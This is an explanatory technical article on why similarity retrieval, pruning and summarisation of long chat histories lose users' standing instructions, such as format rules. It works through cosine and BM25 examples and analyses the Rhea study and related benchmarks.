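# Why similarity-based retrieval and compression of chat history drop standing instructions

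## What are standing instructions, and why do chat systems shorten the conversation?

A standing instruction is a rule that a user gives a chat assistant once and that applies to all later replies or actions until the user changes it or it expires. Examples are "Answer in JSON from now on" (JSON is a text format that other programs can process) and "do not delete any emails until I confirm". The assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. An earlier message affects a new reply only if the software around the model sends that message in again. In long conversations, the software often sends a shortened version of the conversation, which may leave out the rule.

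*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a short conversation that shows what the user then sees. The user opens with "Begin all your responses in the upcoming conversation with the letter o" and adds a limit of 200 words. The assistant answers "ok". Asked whether it is wrong to break an unjust law, it follows the rule by starting with "ok, I'm an artificial intelligence". The user never withdraws the rule, but the next two answers break it. The answer to a question about what sports do for unity and cultural understanding begins with "Sports", and a product description of a paint set for beginners begins with "Introducing".

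The rule that every answer must begin with the letter o is useful as a test, though few people would want it in practice. A few lines of code can check it, and it has no subject matter, so nothing in a question about sport or paint relates to it. Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had already used tasks of this type in *MT-Eval*, with the letter c as their example, after reviewing records of real conversations to see what users ask of assistants. They use the term "global instruction" for an instruction that the user gives in the first turn and the model must follow throughout the dialogue. Hong and colleagues also use the term "functional instruction".

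*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines standing instructions, which it calls "side constraints", as requirements or preferences that govern how the system carries out a task. They apply to later relevant replies and actions until the user revises or revokes them or their scope ends. Removing one leaves the task itself intact. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to email Sarah about running late, and to show a draft before sending anything from now on. The task is to tell Sarah, while the standing instruction to show drafts also covers next week's emails to other people.

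Wang and colleagues sort such rules by what they govern: the system's actions, the information it gives out, how it reaches an answer, its choice among equally good answers, or the form of the text. The rules about the letter o and JSON govern the form of the text. The stakes vary across these kinds, since emptying an inbox does more harm than starting a reply with the wrong letter.

### How an instruction differs from a fact

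Suppose the same user mentions in passing, "my sister lives in Oslo". The remark matters for questions such as what to pack for a visit to her or when to ring her, and such questions usually share a subject with it. If the next hundred questions concern tax law, the system can leave the remark out without making the replies worse. The letter rule applies to all hundred, though none of them is about the rule or hints that it is needed. Hong and colleagues describe such instructions as "pragmatically essential but semantically distant from the current user query".

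The line between facts and standing instructions is somewhat blurred. "I'm allergic to nuts" is phrased as a fact but applies to every recipe. "When I ask about medicines, give doses in milligrams" is phrased as an instruction, but it matters only for questions about medicines, which resemble it. A sentence's grammar matters less than how many replies it affects and whether those replies share its subject. The letter rule is the extreme case because it applies to every reply without sharing a subject with any of them.

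Facts are also easier to recover than standing instructions. An agent, which is an assistant that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a file system or a browser, can reopen a file if it no longer has its contents. But a rule that the user typed into the chat often exists nowhere else, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

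### How the conversation reaches the model

A turn is one message by the user or the assistant. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimate about 1.33 tokens per English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, this includes everything in the request, such as documents and tool results, as well as the reply.

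In the simplest arrangement, the model M receives the full conversation history H followed by the new message x. The reply is M(H + x), where the plus sign joins the two texts end to end. A system that shortens the conversation replaces H with something smaller, C(H).

A user's standing instructions are at greater risk of being lost than the developer's. The developer of a chat application usually writes a system prompt, a text that goes before every request. In the standard procedure that Salle and colleagues describe, the software adds the full system prompt back after shortening the history. A user's instruction is part of an ordinary turn, perhaps alongside a question, and the software treats it like the turns around it. Developers can protect users' instructions in a similar way with an instruction store, a separate list of standing instructions that the software adds to the model's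 input at every turn, whatever the question.

### Why shorten a conversation that fits?

Context windows are now so large that it isn't obvious why chat systems shorten conversations. Several of Anthropic's models accept a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts 1,050,000. Belcak and colleagues count about 753,000 tokens in *War and Peace*. Agents can fill such a window because every file they open and every command they run adds text, but ordinary chats rarely come close.

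Chat systems shorten the conversation partly to reduce cost. Each request includes all the earlier turns, so the total number of tokens the model processes grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains about 100,000 tokens, but the hundred requests together contain about five million. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens, so the input for those requests costs about 40 dollars.

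That sum is too high for a well-built application. Providers can cache input that a new request shares with an earlier one, and Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens to read from the cache. With the history cached, the same conversation costs under 2 dollars, not counting any charge for writing to the cache. But caching works on the beginning of the input, so a system that selects a different set of old turns for each question loses much of the discount. Cached tokens also take up as much of the context window as uncached ones.

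Retail prices also don't fully reflect the expense. A standard model computes over all the previous tokens to generate each new one, so later tokens cost more to produce. Belcak and colleagues found that serving three models with publicly available weights costs between 3.6 and 7 times as much per generated token with a window of 256,000 tokens as with 16,000. Only some providers pass this on to customers. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, whereas Anthropic bills long requests to its million-token models at the standard rate.

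Long inputs also slow the reply down. Belcak and colleagues found that, for several models running on a small machine meant for local use, the wait between tokens roughly doubled as the input grew over the lengths they measured.

The remaining reason is that long inputs can make models less reliable. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models that were current in 2025 on deliberately simple tasks and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even though the difficulty stayed constant. Newer models have closed part of this gap. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested inputs of up to 512,000 tokens and found that the leading commercial models score close to the maximum on tests of recall, where the answer is a fact somewhere in the text. Performance still fell with length on tasks that require the model to work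 out the current state of something after a long series of changes, or to infer a pattern from many observations. A strong model of 2026 can therefore usually find one sentence in half a million tokens, but following an instruction in every reply is a different task, and models can get worse at it even when the full history is there.

Developers therefore shorten the conversation before the context window is full. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends keeping the active context small because response quality degrades as a conversation grows. Agent software typically waits until the window is 90 to 95 percent full, according to Salle and colleagues, but *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to act at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. Since 5,000 tokens is under 4,000 English words, a rule from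 the first message can be at risk well before most people would call the conversation long.

### Four ways of shortening

The general word for making a history shorter is compression, whether a system removes turns or tokens, stores the text in fewer vectors (lists of numbers inside the model) or summarises it. Retrieval reaches the same end by selection. Four methods account for most of what systems do to the text itself:

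- Keep the latest turns. The system passes on the last five turns, say, and discards everything older; chat interfaces such as claude.ai can manage the window on this "first in, first out" basis, as Anthropic notes.
- Retrieve similar turns. The system scores all the stored turns against the current question and passes only the best-scoring ones to the model. The score is usually semantic similarity, the closeness of two embeddings, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
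- Prune turns or tokens. A fixed rule or a small model decides what is dispensable: Anthropic's *Context editing* offers a rule that clears old tool results once the conversation passes a set length, while a program called LLMLingua deletes single tokens that it rates as redundant.
- Write a summary. In compaction, a language model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history, and the conversation continues from there. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this as a service that starts on its own once the token count crosses a threshold.

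Products combine these methods in different ways. Anthropic's compaction can keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the earlier ones, and the coding agent that Salle and colleagues studied can clear old tool outputs first and summarise later.

Only retrieval relies on semantic similarity, and older retrieval methods count shared words instead. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the letter rule is unlikely to score well against a question about sport. Keeping the latest turns selects by age alone. Pruning goes by age, type of content or estimated redundancy. A summary depends on what the model writing it treats as important for continuing the task, which involves meaning but no similarity score. Hong and colleagues write as though compression and retrieval both work by semantic similarity, which is a good description of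 retrieval but not of the other methods.

Of these methods, usually only retrieval uses the current question. In the notation above, retrieval computes C(H, x), while the other three methods ordinarily compute C(H) before the user asks x. Retrieval can therefore drop a rule that is unrelated to the current question, then bring it back for the next question if that question resembles the rule. Once a summary that omits the rule has replaced the history, no later question can bring the rule back unless the system has kept the original text.

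### Retention and compliance

When the paint-set description begins with "Introducing", the rule may have been missing from the text the model received, or it may have been there and had no effect. Retention means that an instruction is still present in the shortened history, and compliance means that the reply or action obeys it.

Wang and colleagues measure retention and compliance separately. To measure retention, they have a language model judge whether the shortened history still contains the rule, even if reworded. To measure compliance, they ask the model being tested a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeys the rule.

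A model can pick the answer that follows the rule by chance, just as a reply about sport might happen to open with "Over the centuries". Wang and colleagues therefore also ask the question after a full history that never contained the rule, to measure how often the model complies without it. In another test, they paste the rule directly before the question, after a shortened history, to measure how often the model can comply when the rule is certain to be present.

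The conversation about unjust laws, sport and paint is a case of failed compliance. It is only a few turns long, and Hong and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's attention, which is how it weights different parts of its input, rather than to removal of the rule. The user could have seen the same replies if the software had discarded the first turn. Telling the two cases apart requires inspecting what the model received, which is not always possible. OpenAI's compaction service, for example, returns the shortened history as an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret, so its users can test compliance but cannot check retention directly.

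## How does similarity ranking choose what to keep, and why does a format rule score low?

Retrieval makes a new selection for every question. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The software splits the history into units, such as single turns or pairs of a user's message and the reply.
2. A neural network called an embedding model converts each unit into its embedding, which is a vector. The system stores the vectors, so it does this only once per unit.
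3. When the user asks a question, the same model converts the question into a vector.
4. The system computes the cosine similarity between the question's vector and each stored vector.
5. It keeps the k highest-scoring units, or every unit that scores above a threshold, and adds their text to the model's input along with the question.

For a question vector q and a turn vector t, the cosine similarity is

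cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)

The dot product q · t multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives a score that depends only on the vectors' directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Keeping the top k units gives the model the same number each time, however poor the matches are. A threshold keeps only units that score high enough, so the number varies and can be zero. Some systems use both. The chatbot in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) takes the top k memories, then discards any that score below a fixed threshold, to keep irrelevant ones out of the reply. A sensible threshold depends on the embedding model. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026)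 used 0.864 for BGE-large, the level at which unrelated words stopped passing.

*Frugal Prompting for Dialog Models* (Santra, Basak and colleagues, 2023) tests an early version of similarity ranking for chat. Its "Semantic-k" method selects the k past utterances most similar to the latest one, averaging the scores of two embedding methods. The paper compares this with keeping the latest utterances, summarising the history and sending all of it. For most of the models tested, the single most similar utterance gave the best quality per token. But the test conversations were people chatting about their interests or an assigned topic, so the result has little bearing on rules about how to reply.

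### Matching words instead of meanings

BM25 is one of the older methods that count shared words. For a question q and a turn t, the usual formula is

BM25(q, t) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, t) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(w, t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length(t) / average length))

The sum runs over the words w in the question. f(w, t) is the number of times w occurs in turn t, and IDF(w) gives rarer words more weight. The constants k₁ and b, often set to 1.2 and 0.75, limit the benefit of repeating a word and reduce the scores of long turns.

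In BM25, a query word that is missing from a turn adds nothing to that turn's score. "Which team scored most on Saturday?" and "Answer in JSON from now on" share only the word "on", which occurs in so many turns that it has almost no weight. Unlike BM25, an embedding model can match "goalkeeper" with "football", but neither method connects football with JSON.

### A worked example

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Each vector below is invented and has only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns sport, programming and the form of replies.

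- The question about Saturday's match: (1, 0, 0.1)
- An earlier turn about football: (0.9, 0.1, 0.1)
- The rule "Answer in JSON from now on": (0.1, 0.1, 1)

For the football turn, the dot product is 0.9 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.91. The vector lengths are about 1.005 and 0.911, so the cosine is 0.91 / 0.916, or about 0.99. For the rule, the dot product is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the vector lengths are about 1.005 and 1.010, so the cosine is about 0.20. If the conversation contains five such football turns and k is five, they all rank above the rule, and the model answers without it.

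A format rule scores low because similarity scores mainly measure whether two texts share a subject, and the rule shares no subject with most of the questions it governs. The system passes only a limited number of turns to the model. In a long conversation, enough turns share the question's subject to reach that limit, so the rule is usually left out.

### What happens when the needed memory has a different subject

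This kind of search relies on the assumption that any memory needed to answer a question will be close to that question under some score the system can compute. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) call this the "retrieval hypothesis" and build a benchmark, InMind, from cases where they expected it to fail. In one, a user mentions a nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour, but that fact appears in neither message.

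Each of the 125 tasks places one such fact in a long history. With the fact directly in its input, GPT-5-mini gave an appropriate answer 84 percent of the time. Simple retrieval supplied the fact in only 0.8 percent of tasks with a small embedding model called MiniLM, 6.4 percent with OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large, and 3.2 percent with BM25. When the researchers asked about the fact directly ("what am I allergic to?"), the same three systems answered correctly 92, 98 and 54 percent of the time, so the facts were stored but the tasks' indirect questions rarely retrieved them.

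These percentages measure retrieval when the needed memory doesn't resemble the question. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because BM25 or MiniLM found an obvious match between the question and the fact. The benchmark doesn't measure how often retrieval fails in ordinary use, and it tests personal facts but no format rules.

A format rule is in one way an easier case. Connecting nuts to macarons takes knowledge of baking, but the JSON rule applies to the football question because the user said "from now on", which a system can recognise without seeing the question. Cosine similarity doesn't rank the rule higher for those words, because it measures only how close the rule is to the question.

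### How other turns crowd out the needed one

A memory can rank too low to be retrieved even when it shares the question's subject. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the operations inside four memory systems and traced wrong answers to the operations that caused them. Retrieval errors were frequent in all three systems that use retrieval, partly because each returned only ten memories.

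Their analysis of one of them, Mem0, describes a "semantic genericity failure", in which the specific memory that answers the question ranks below more general ones on the same subject. In one case, Mem0 had stored the fact that a man called Calvin had recently got a Ferrari, but the search returned vague memories about vehicles and about Calvin.

A language model wrote this analysis from automatic diagnoses, and Deng and colleagues warn that some of the errors it identifies may contain minor inaccuracies. When they checked the diagnostic tool against human labels, its better version found the right operation in 59 percent of the Mem0 cases. The pattern is plausible, but the analysis doesn't show how common it is. The analysis also covers facts rather than standing instructions, but if a memory about a Ferrari can rank below other memories about cars, a rule about JSON should rank even lower.

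Crowding increases as the conversation grows. Barman and colleagues model it by supposing that new memories arrive at random and that each has a small probability μ of landing close enough to an old one to compete with it. After an average of Λ arrivals, the chance that the old memory still has no competitor is

R = e^(−μΛ)

If one new memory in a hundred competes with the needed one, the chance that no competitor has arrived is 37 percent after 100 new memories and under 1 percent after 500. This model covers competitors that resemble the needed memory. A format rule has far more competitors, because any turn closer to the question than the rule can take its place.

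### The system must retrieve the rule every time

Suppose a user asks for JSON and then asks 20 questions, and retrieval includes the rule 90 percent of the time, independently for each question. The chance that retrieval includes the rule all 20 times is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The rule reaches the model for 18 of the 20 replies on average, but a program that reads the replies as JSON can fail at the first one written in ordinary prose. For a 90 percent chance of including the rule all 20 times, retrieval would need to include it 99.5 percent of the time.

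A fact has to be retrieved only when a question depends on it. If the user's sister lives in Oslo and one question in the conversation is about her, a 90 percent retrieval rate gives a 90 percent chance that the fact will be available for that question.

Real misses probably aren't independent. While a user stays on one subject, the scores change little from one question to the next, so the rule tends to be present or absent for long stretches. If the average is still 90 percent, the chance of keeping the rule for a whole conversation is then higher than 12 percent. In the extreme case, nine conversations out of ten have the rule throughout and the tenth never has it.

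### Harder cases

Some standing instructions are closer to the questions than the JSON rule is. The table uses the same invented scale for four kinds of turn. The football question is again (1, 0, 0.1), the programming question is (0.1, 1, 0.1), and a request to show the league table in a clearer format is (0.7, 0, 0.7).

| Stored turn | Football question | Programming question | Request about the table's format |
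|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary football turn (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| "Answer in JSON from now on" (0.1, 0.1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| "When I ask about code, give version numbers" (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Long football message that ends with the JSON rule (0.82, 0.1, 0.19) | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

Similarity is a reasonable guide for the rule about version numbers, because the rule applies only to programming questions and scores high for those and low for questions about football. In a long conversation about code, however, other turns can outrank the rule, since an ordinary programming turn such as (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores almost 1 against the same programming question. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the rule, but a top-five selection would drop it once there were five such turns.

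The long football message is nine parts football and one part rule. It scores 0.98 for the football question, so the system selects it for its football content and the JSON rule reaches the model with it. When the user moves on to programming, the score falls to 0.23 and the system drops the message, including the rule. For a plain question about format, (0, 0, 1), the message scores only 0.22, while the rule in its own turn scores 0.99.

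Long texts cause a similar problem in embedding models, although these models don't average a text's parts this neatly. In *Back to Basics*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval of whole chat sessions, each represented by one vector. The share of needed sessions among the top three results fell from about 44 percent for short sessions to under 30 percent for long ones. They improved retrieval by scoring each turn separately and giving the session the score of its highest-scoring turn.

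Splitting a long message into sentences would also make the JSON rule easier to find for a question about format, but it would separate the rule from the football text that had been getting it selected. Some embedding models limit the length of their input. One version of MiniLM processes at most 256 tokens, or about 190 words, so a rule at the end of a longer message may not affect the vector at all.

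A question that mentions format raises the rule's similarity score considerably, though in this example only to the level of an ordinary football turn. Retrieval would easily find the rule if the user asked, "What format did I ask you to use?" This can mislead users, who often test an assistant's memory by asking what it remembers. As Li and colleagues point out, retrieval handles such questions well, so a correct answer doesn't show that the assistant will use the memory when the user asks about something else.

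### Would a better search help?

A larger k helps only if it exceeds the number of turns that outrank the rule. If 60 of 100 stored turns are closer to the question than the rule is, the system must retrieve 61 turns to include the rule, so it leaves out only 39.

*Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of k on the InMind tasks, where each question has 241 past exchanges. MiniLM placed the needed exchange in the top five for 2.4 percent of tasks and in the top ten for 8.8 percent. For BM25, the figures were 4.8 and 5.6 percent. Picking ten exchanges at random would succeed about 4 percent of the time. The scores are low partly because the benchmark's makers had used these two methods to remove easy cases. Still, the individual rankings show how large k might have to be. When a user with asthma asked about choosing a family pet, MiniLM ranked the message about asthma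 107th and BM25 ranked it last.

Query rewriting changes the question before the search, and it works well when the question is incomplete. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a failure in which the user wrote "List them in the order they appear" and the system left out the earlier turn that explained "them" because its similarity score was too low. Replacing the pronoun with the missing noun would probably have fixed this. The rewriting rules in *HiMeS* (2026) fill in such pronouns and omissions, but they leave a question unchanged if it is unrelated to the earlier conversation. "Which team scored most on Saturday?" is already complete, so it has no pronoun or omission to fill in.

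A rewriter could also guess what else might matter. Li and colleagues argue in *Jetriever* that this is hopeless for personal facts, because a model given only a question about getting a cat would have to cover lilies, allergies, lease clauses and countless other hazards. The objection is weaker for standing instructions, because one extra search for "What has the user said about how to reply?" would cover many of them. That search would be the same at every turn and should return nearly the same rules, so a developer could run it once and save the result as an instruction store.

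Reranking adds a second model that reads the question together with each candidate on a shortlist and reorders them. It can improve ordinary retrieval a good deal. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 rerankers on shortlists of up to 100 memories, and the best raised the score for finding material in past conversations from 51 to 66 out of 100. But a reranker can't restore a turn the first search left off the shortlist, and a shortlist of 100 would have missed the message about asthma.

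If the conversation is short enough for the shortlist to include everything, the result depends on what the reranker measures. A reranker that measures shared subject matter will put the rule near the bottom again. Jetriever skips the similarity search and uses a model to estimate the probability that each stored exchange contains personal information needed for a good answer. It ranked the needed exchange first in 85 percent of the InMind tasks, at a cost of about 0.8 cents per question, which shows that ranking can work when the score measures usefulness. Li and colleagues didn't try it on format rules, and a developer would have to reword the criterion, since "answer in JSON" is not really personal information. The system would also pay to score the rule again at every turn, even though the rule always applies.

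Word matching, as in BM25, helps when a question repeats a distinctive word from the rule, as "Convert this JSON file" would. In tests by Barman and colleagues, BM25 also showed no forgetting as similar memories accumulated, but its results agreed with those of cosine similarity on only 15.5 percent of questions. BM25 doesn't help with a football question, which shares almost no words with the rule.

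### Do embedding benchmarks test for this?

A developer who wants a better embedding model might consult the Long-horizon Memory Embedding Benchmark (LMEB). Zhao and colleagues used 22 datasets to compare 30 models, scoring each by how high it ranks the right memories in its first ten results. Past conversations were the weakest area for 24 of the models, and the best score there was about 60 out of 100.

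LMEB doesn't appear to test standing instructions. Its dataset descriptions cover past events, facts from conversations, user preferences, general knowledge, tools and records of how to carry out tasks. In a typical example, the question is "When is Melanie planning on going camping?" and the right memory is a message in which Melanie talks about going camping next month. Both are about Melanie's trip and contain the word "camping", but a format rule and a question about football have no such overlap. The benchmark does use "task instructions", but these are prompts that specify what the embedding model should look for.

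The items in LMEB most like rules are procedures for agents, some of which include a note on when to use them. One applies "When a user requests stock information", and the matching question asks for a share price. Similarity ranking can find this procedure, just as it can find the rule about version numbers. A model could therefore score well on LMEB and still rank "Answer in JSON from now on" near the bottom for almost every question.

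*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing memory for standing instructions. Its benchmark includes records of how an agent should work with a particular user, such as limits on the agent's behaviour and agreed procedures. In the main recall test, though, language models read the stored memories and choose which ones a question needs, so the scores don't measure cosine ranking.

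## What happened when researchers tested this directly?

The most direct test is the Rhea study, which Hong and colleagues published in December 2025. They argue that standard retrieval methods "often inadvertently discard critical user constraints". They built a system, also called Rhea, that stores standing instructions separately, and tested versions of it with components missing. Adding similarity retrieval to a version with no separate store for instructions lowered its compliance score from 7.37 to 1.95 out of 10.

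### How Rhea builds the model's input

Rhea has two memories. The first, called instructional memory, stores standing instructions. A small classifier checks each user message for them, and if it detects one, Rhea places that message at the start of the model's input from then on.

The second, episodic memory, stores the text of each user message and the model's reply, along with a compressed copy of the reply that consists of eight vectors regardless of the reply's length. Rhea doesn't compress the user's messages, because Hong and colleagues regard the model's own long and sometimes mistaken replies as the main source of noise. The same language model compresses old replies and writes new ones, using a different small set of added weights for each task. The researchers trained the two sets together so that the eight vectors would preserve what helps the model write later replies.

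When the user asks a question, Rhea converts it into eight vectors as well. It then computes the cosine similarity between each of the question's vectors and each of a stored reply's vectors. The highest of these 64 values is the score of the exchange:

score(i) = max cos(q_a, v_b), for a and b from 1 to 8

Here q_a is one of the question's vectors and v_b is one of the vectors for the reply in exchange i. Two thresholds determine what happens next:

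- Above 0.8, the model receives the full text of the message and the reply.
- From 0.5 to 0.8, it receives the text of the message and the eight vectors for the reply.
- Below 0.5, it receives nothing from the exchange. The exchange stays in storage, and Rhea scores it again for the next question.

The final input consists of the instructional memory, the selected exchanges and the new question, in that order.

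### The task and its score

The researchers measured compliance using the part of MT-Eval's "recollection" task that tests standing instructions. Kwan and colleagues chose 14 rules for it, including starting with a certain letter, answering in JSON, avoiding commas and writing only in capitals. They wrote two ten-exchange conversations for each rule, or 280 exchanges in total. The questions ask for information or pieces of writing on varied subjects, so they rarely relate to the rule.

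A program checks each reply against the rule, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement. The score is the average number of replies that obey the rule, scaled to a maximum of 10. A score of 1.95 means about two replies in ten obeyed the rule.

Kwan and colleagues had already tested a version of Mistral-7B, the small open model on which Rhea is based, with the full chat history. It scored 7.54 when the rule and the question were in the same message, but only 5.25 over a whole conversation. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with correct ones, the score rose to 7.29. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from the model imitating its own earlier replies that broke the rule.

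The average also combines very different results for individual rules. Mistral-7B wrote JSON in eight exchanges out of ten, started with the required letter in 1.5 and avoided commas in none. These counts are only a rough guide, because they average 4.0 across all 14 rules, not 5.25, but they suggest that a model this weak will break some rules however well the system preserves them.

### What each component contributed

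Hong and colleagues tested four versions on this task:

| Version | What the model receives | Compliance (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Full history | 5.76 |
| With episodic memory | All exchanges, with compressed replies | 7.37 |
| With episodic memory and retrieval | Only exchanges that score at least 0.5 | 1.95 |
| Complete Rhea | The same selection, plus the instructional memory | 8.18 |

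The paper compares 1.95 with the complete system's 8.18, which shows how much the instructional memory helps once retrieval is in place. Comparing 1.95 with 7.37 shows the harm from retrieval more clearly, because those two versions differ only in whether they use retrieval. The 5.76 is a less suitable baseline because it comes from the original Mistral-7B, without the extra training that the other versions received.

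The missing rule must account for most of the fall in score. Retrieval also removes other exchanges, including earlier replies that followed the rule and could have served as examples. But complete Rhea selects exchanges in the same way, puts back only the rule, and scores 8.18. If losing the examples were the main problem, restoring the rule alone would have helped little.

Retrieval also replaces the compressed replies of high-scoring exchanges with their full text. This could lower compliance, because full replies bring back the model's mistakes. In another test, a version of Rhea that kept every reply in full scored 6.63, about 1.5 points below the complete system. That drop is much smaller than the 5.4 points lost when the researchers added retrieval.

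The difference is also too large to be explained by a few conversations. With 28 conversations, one that goes from full compliance to none lowers the average by 0.36 points, so the fall from 7.37 to 1.95 is equivalent to about 15 conversations doing so. The complete system's lead over the version with only compressed replies, 8.18 against 7.37, is equivalent to just over two. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that retrieval dropped the rules than that the complete system is better than keeping every exchange.

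Hong and colleagues also plotted compliance over the conversation and report that it decays rapidly in standard systems, either because retrieval removes the rule or because later text overwhelms it in the full history. Rhea's compliance stays above 8.1, which they describe as "near-perfect", but at that level almost one reply in five still breaks the rule, even though the rule is nearly always in the model's input.

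### The score compares the question with the reply

Hong and colleagues attribute the result to the low similarity between the rule and the questions, but their formula compares the question with the assistant's reply to the rule, not with the rule itself. In the published examples, that reply is just "ok".

"Ok" has no topic either, so a poor match with a question about sport is unsurprising. But whether a rule is retrieved then depends on how the assistant acknowledged it. "Understood, I will answer in JSON" would get a different score from "ok", even though the user's rule is the same.

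The experiment therefore shows that one kind of similarity retrieval loses standing instructions. It doesn't test the more common design, which compares the question with the user's message or the whole exchange, so the 1.95 figure doesn't measure how often that design loses a format rule.

Hong and colleagues don't report retention, such as how often the exchange containing the rule scored below 0.5. The result for the complete system makes removal the likely explanation, but how often it happened is unknown. They also ran no test without the rule, so some of the remaining 1.95 points may come from replies that met a rule by chance.

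### How far the result depends on the settings

With a low enough threshold, Rhea would never remove an exchange, and the version without instructional memory should score close to 7 again. The fall to 1.95 therefore depends on setting the threshold at 0.5. The researchers tried other thresholds on MT-Eval. Compliance was highest with a lower threshold of 0.5 and declined at both 0.4 and 0.6, while moving the upper threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference. But they appear to have tested these settings only on the complete system, where the instructional memory keeps the rules whatever the threshold. The study has no result for the version without that memory at a looser setting, so developers can't learn from it how much history a system would have to keep to retain the rules.

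The choice of model matters less for this question. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. In the tests by Kwan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 9.71 on the same task with the full history, against 5.25 for Mistral-7B. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes with a rule it can see, but it can't obey a rule that the software has removed unless it can guess the rule from earlier replies. If every retrieved reply is in JSON, a good model may continue in JSON. Otherwise, retrieval could lower a strong model's score by more than it lowered Mistral-7B's, because the strong model starts from a higher score.

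### Overall quality scores can hide the loss

Hong and colleagues also compared Rhea with common ways of shortening a conversation. GPT-4 rated the overall quality of the replies from 0 to 10. MT-Eval conversations have 5 to 12 exchanges, while those in a second benchmark, Long-MT-Bench+, have more than 60 on average.

| Method | MT-Eval | Long-MT-Bench+ |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 7.77 | 6.32 |
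| BM25, best five exchanges | 7.82 | 6.65 |
| Latest five exchanges | 7.76 | 5.03 |
| All exchanges, with compressed replies | 7.83 | 4.55 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes tokens) | 4.18 | 1.50 |
| Summary | 6.83 | 1.49 |
| Complete Rhea | 8.28 | 7.36 |

BM25 does slightly better than the full history on both benchmarks. From this table alone, retrieval looks harmless or even helpful.

The explanation for Long-MT-Bench+ is that it mainly tests recall. Pan, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *On Memory Construction and Retrieval for Personalized Conversational Agents* (2025). They joined five shorter conversations into one of about 65 exchanges and 19,000 tokens, then had GPT-4 write a question about each topic, using 54 questions by human experts as examples. The shorter conversations come from the benchmark in *MemoChat* (2023). In one example there, the user discusses machine learning, spends more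 than seven exchanges on other topics and then asks how many types of machine learning came up. Retrieval works best on questions like this, which share a subject with the exchange that answers them.

In their own tests, Pan and colleagues found a larger advantage for retrieval. With a newer version of Mistral-7B, the three exchanges that BM25 ranked highest produced a score of 83 out of 100, compared with 79 for the full history. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the scores were 83 and 64. Retrieval helps with these questions, but a system could lose every format rule and still score well on them.

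MT-Eval includes standing instructions, but they have little weight in the overall score. The instruction task makes up half of one of the benchmark's four categories. If the overall score is the plain average of the categories, as it is in the original benchmark, the instruction task's fall from 7.37 to 1.95 would lower the overall score by less than 0.7 points. A modest improvement on the other tasks could offset that.

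BM25 may also have kept many of the rules on MT-Eval. A method that always selects five earlier exchanges keeps all of them when there are five or fewer, and more than half when there are nine. Hong and colleagues report compliance scores only for versions of their own system and the full history, not for BM25, the latest five exchanges, the summary or LLMLingua-2.

Developers might accept retrieval even though it removed the rules in the compliance test, because it seems to help with other tasks. The version with compressed replies and no retrieval did well on compliance, at 7.37, but scored only 4.55 on Long-MT-Bench+, where complete Rhea scored 7.36. That benchmark depends little on instructional memory, so most of the gain probably comes from retrieval.

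Another test by Hong and colleagues also supports selecting exchanges when the needed ones share a subject. The test divided one task's requirements among several messages. On tasks that call for a sequence of actions, Mistral-7B got 63 percent right when it received all the requirements at once and 5 percent when they were divided. With the requirements divided, complete Rhea got 51 percent right. The researchers credit episodic memory, but they ran this test only with the instructional memory in place, and that memory might have stored some of the requirements.

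### The very low scores for summaries and pruning

The scores of about 1.5 for the summary and LLMLingua-2 are hard to accept as general measurements of those methods. Hong and colleagues attribute LLMLingua-2's score to its pruning of functional instructions, but the questions in Long-MT-Bench+ rarely depend on such instructions. The researchers say the summary mixed useful material with noise and lost key details. Losing details would lower the score, but using only the latest five exchanges also leaves out most of the older material and still scored 5.03.

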